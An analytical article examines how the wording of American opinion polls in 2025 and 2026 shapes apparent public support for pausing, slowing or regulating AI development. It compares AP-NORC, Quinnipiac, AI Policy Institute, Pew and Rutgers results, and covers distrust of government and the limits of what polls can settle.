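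The AP-NORC poll overlapped with Quinnipiac's but found less support for slowing down. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. The 64% is 13 points below the 77% who told Quinnipiac that companies should stop or slow down. The margin of error for the difference is about 4.5 points, so chance can't explain it. Quinnipiac's question mentioned safety, which gives people a reason to slow down, whereas AP-NORC asked only about speed.

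There is little sign that the summer's testing incidents made more people think AI was moving too fast. In February, 63% told Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly, almost the same as AP-NORC's figure in September. Pew recorded another 16% as not sure. Without them, its figure would have been 75% (63 ÷ 84), so the comparison doesn't suggest a rise.

About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China. In the Quinnipiac poll, however, 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China. Claims Journal points out that the Quinnipiac result doesn't show how people rank that goal against safety. AP-NORC's ratings suggest that most people put human control ahead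 of competing with China, although respondents didn't have to choose between the two.

### The alternative to a pause

A pause in AI development can look popular or unpopular depending on the alternatives a poll offers. The best example is the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute, an American group that advocates AI safety rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 and made them choose between pairs of policies. One policy was a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. The table compares the survey's results with those of two September polls.

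| Poll | Alternative to a pause or ban | Chose the pause or ban | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Quinnipiac | Slowing down, or either of two other options | 30% | 47% for slowing down |
| *Politico* | Continuing development for its benefits | 48% | 31% |
| AI Policy Institute | No regulation | 63% | 17% |

The two AI Policy Institute results come from the same survey, so different samples can't explain the 42-point gap. Most people who chose a ban over no regulation evidently wanted some protection and would have accepted a milder form. The polls in the middle rows used different samples and wording, but they fit the same pattern. A campaigner could accurately quote the 63%, and a company lobbyist the 21%.

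The same thing happened with local data centres. When the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, 57% chose a ban. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems had to meet safety and security standards, with protections such as retraining for workers. In a Quinnipiac poll that offered no alternatives, 72% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, up from 65% in March. Some of that opposition might soften if a developer offered conditions, though AI safety rules would not affect electricity prices.

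### When the question mentions a cost

Support for caution remains high when pollsters mention its possible drawbacks. In a Harris poll reported in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23% preferred speed even if it led to mistakes. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favoured careful development to manage risks, while two in ten favoured rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

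Those questions still make caution sound attractive, because few people want to defend mistakes and respondents can choose "careful" without accepting that China will win. When *Politico*'s poll raised the risk of falling behind other countries, opinion was divided. This suggests that voters want caution most when they can hope it won't mean falling behind.

Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found less support for strict rules than the Axios Harris poll did. In the Rutgers survey, conducted from 5 July to 1 August 2026, 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation, leaving 16% who chose neither. The two sides in the Axios Harris poll add up to 100%. Among people who took a side in the Rutgers survey, 70% wanted strict regulation (59 ÷ 84), which is much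 closer to the 77% in the Axios Harris poll. Part of the difference between the two polls therefore comes from whether people could avoid choosing.

About three quarters of the Rutgers respondents also wanted employers, companies and schools to disclose when they use AI to evaluate people or make decisions about them, and fewer than 6% disagreed. Disclosure costs little and doesn't restrict the technology, so requiring it might be an uncontroversial first law.

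### Campaigners' polls and industry's arguments

Campaign groups often get bigger majorities by asking about a goal without mentioning its drawbacks. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements, and this one included no reason to object. Respondents also weren't told how the switch would work, so someone thinking of cutting the power to a data centre and someone thinking of government licences for computer chips could both have agreed.

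Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), which Demand Progress published, asked whether companies should have to prove their systems safe before release. The question did not mention delay, expense or what would count as proof. The survey also asked whether AI could be dangerous, giving weapons of mass destruction and blackmail as examples. Sixty-three per cent said yes, though the figure might well have been lower without the examples.

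In the October 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), nearly three quarters of adults favoured slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until companies proved their systems safe. At least a third must have supported both policies. A government could not carry out both at once, and the figures don't show which one people would choose.

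Wording is less of a problem for the AI Policy Institute's broader finding that people want oversight, because the institute asked about oversight in eight ways and found majority support each time. The smallest majority, 59%, wanted the most capable models to undergo national-security testing, and the largest, 78%, preferred mandatory standards to no regulation. The 78% question was lopsided, because its standards were meant to prevent AI from helping to make biological weapons, while the alternative left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. Given a plainer choice between required and voluntary government review, 65% still chose required review and 22% chose voluntary. The institute also published its full questions and results, so critics can compare the wordings.

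Its sample deserves more caution. The institute recruited from online opt-in panels. It found that 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and over. Pew's probability-based survey that month found 55% of adults under 30 more concerned than excited. The age groups and questions differ slightly, but young people who volunteer for online surveys may also be keener on technology than others their age.

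The institute also calls partisan differences negligible, which is true of its questions about principles. On the off switch, for example, the parties were five points apart. They differed much more on pace in an AP-NORC poll, in which 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast.

Campaigners can also choose which polls to quote. In April, seven months before it joined the lawsuit against the AI companies, Public Citizen (2026) wrote a memo listing poll results in favour of regulation. One is from an August 2023 poll in which 82% of voters didn't trust technology executives to regulate themselves. The memo gives the date, but its heading uses the present tense to describe what Americans "reject", so a reader who saw only the heading might think the result was current.

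Companies and their trade groups could as easily write questions that favour them. A pollster who asked whether America should let China overtake it in AI would probably find a large majority against. Axios and Fox News have already put milder versions of the industry's main arguments to voters. Axios mentioned delayed breakthroughs and Fox News mentioned China, and voters preferred caution by a wide margin both times. Fox News asked again in May 2026, mostly through live telephone interviews, and found that voters considered regulation urgent and ranked safeguards ahead of innovation. So the preference for caution doesn't come only from campaign groups or from people who volunteer for online panels.

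### Wanting rules from a government people doubt

Many people who want AI regulated don't trust the government to do it. In Pew's February survey, 67% of adults doubted the government and 59% doubted the companies. These figures imply that between 26% (67 + 59 − 100) and 59% doubted both. Moving responsibility from Anthropic or OpenAI to a federal agency would still leave it with a body these people distrust.

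The two opinions are easier to reconcile if people fear that the government will do too little. In May, 67% told CBS News that the government probably or certainly would not act on AI. In March, 74% had told the Quinnipiac University Poll that it was not doing enough to regulate AI. People who give these answers and also tell Pew that they lack confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI probably want more regulation. But people who expect clumsy rules or favours for the biggest companies would also tell Pew that they lack confidence, and they might oppose a new agency. In the 2023 poll that Public Citizen quoted, 82% distrusted executives to regulate themselves, but only 56% supported a federal agency to regulate AI.

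People often prefer scientists or independent bodies when given a choice. The Future of Life Institute asked who should determine the development of advanced AI, and the top three choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with AI companies fourth. The 86% in Quinnipiac's poll supported "independent safety standards", with no mention of who would write or enforce them. Some supporters may have imagined a government agency and others a body independent of politicians, and a bill would disappoint one group. Balara found little agreement among voters on who should regulate AI.

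The outside assessors now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI only partly meet the demand for independence, because they can't stop a release. The AI Policy Institute found that people preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. They seem to want a body independent of the companies but with legal power over them. Only the government can grant that power, so distrust of government limits what an independent assessor can achieve.

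Another way to deal with distrust is to divide regulatory power between the federal government and the states. Half of the institute's respondents would let states regulate AI until Congress passes a federal law, and another 20% would let states set their own rules indefinitely. 16% would bar states from doing so. Voters who distrust the federal government may like having a second regulator, but developers would then have to follow different rules in different states.

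### What a majority can settle

These polls are good evidence that most Americans would accept slower AI development in return for more safety, so company leaders who say the American public demands speed are wrong. Public opinion matters for policy because the public would bear much of the harm if something went wrong, and because expert knowledge alone can't determine how much risk people should accept for faster medical research or economic growth.

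The same polls can't show that a particular measure would make AI safer. Voters have no special insight into technical questions, such as whether a limit on perplexity would slow dangerous progress. The effect of an American slowdown on China depends on what China does. Even the popular off switch would be hard to guarantee for open-weight models, because developers can't recall them. A strict law might therefore ban such models, and the pollsters didn't ask people whether they wanted that.

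People can also support a condition without seeing its consequences. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. If no company can show this for many years, the condition becomes a long ban. Yet only 21% chose a temporary ban on more powerful AI when they could have safety standards instead. The two questions described different systems, so the answers don't strictly contradict each other, but a legislator who relied on the 82% could lose much of that support once the condition began to block products.

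People can also support a policy without caring enough to vote on it. Few Americans name AI as the country's top problem, while a company facing a costly rule has a strong reason to fight it. This may be why such large majorities have so far led to a voluntary accord in Washington but no federal law requiring independent tests.
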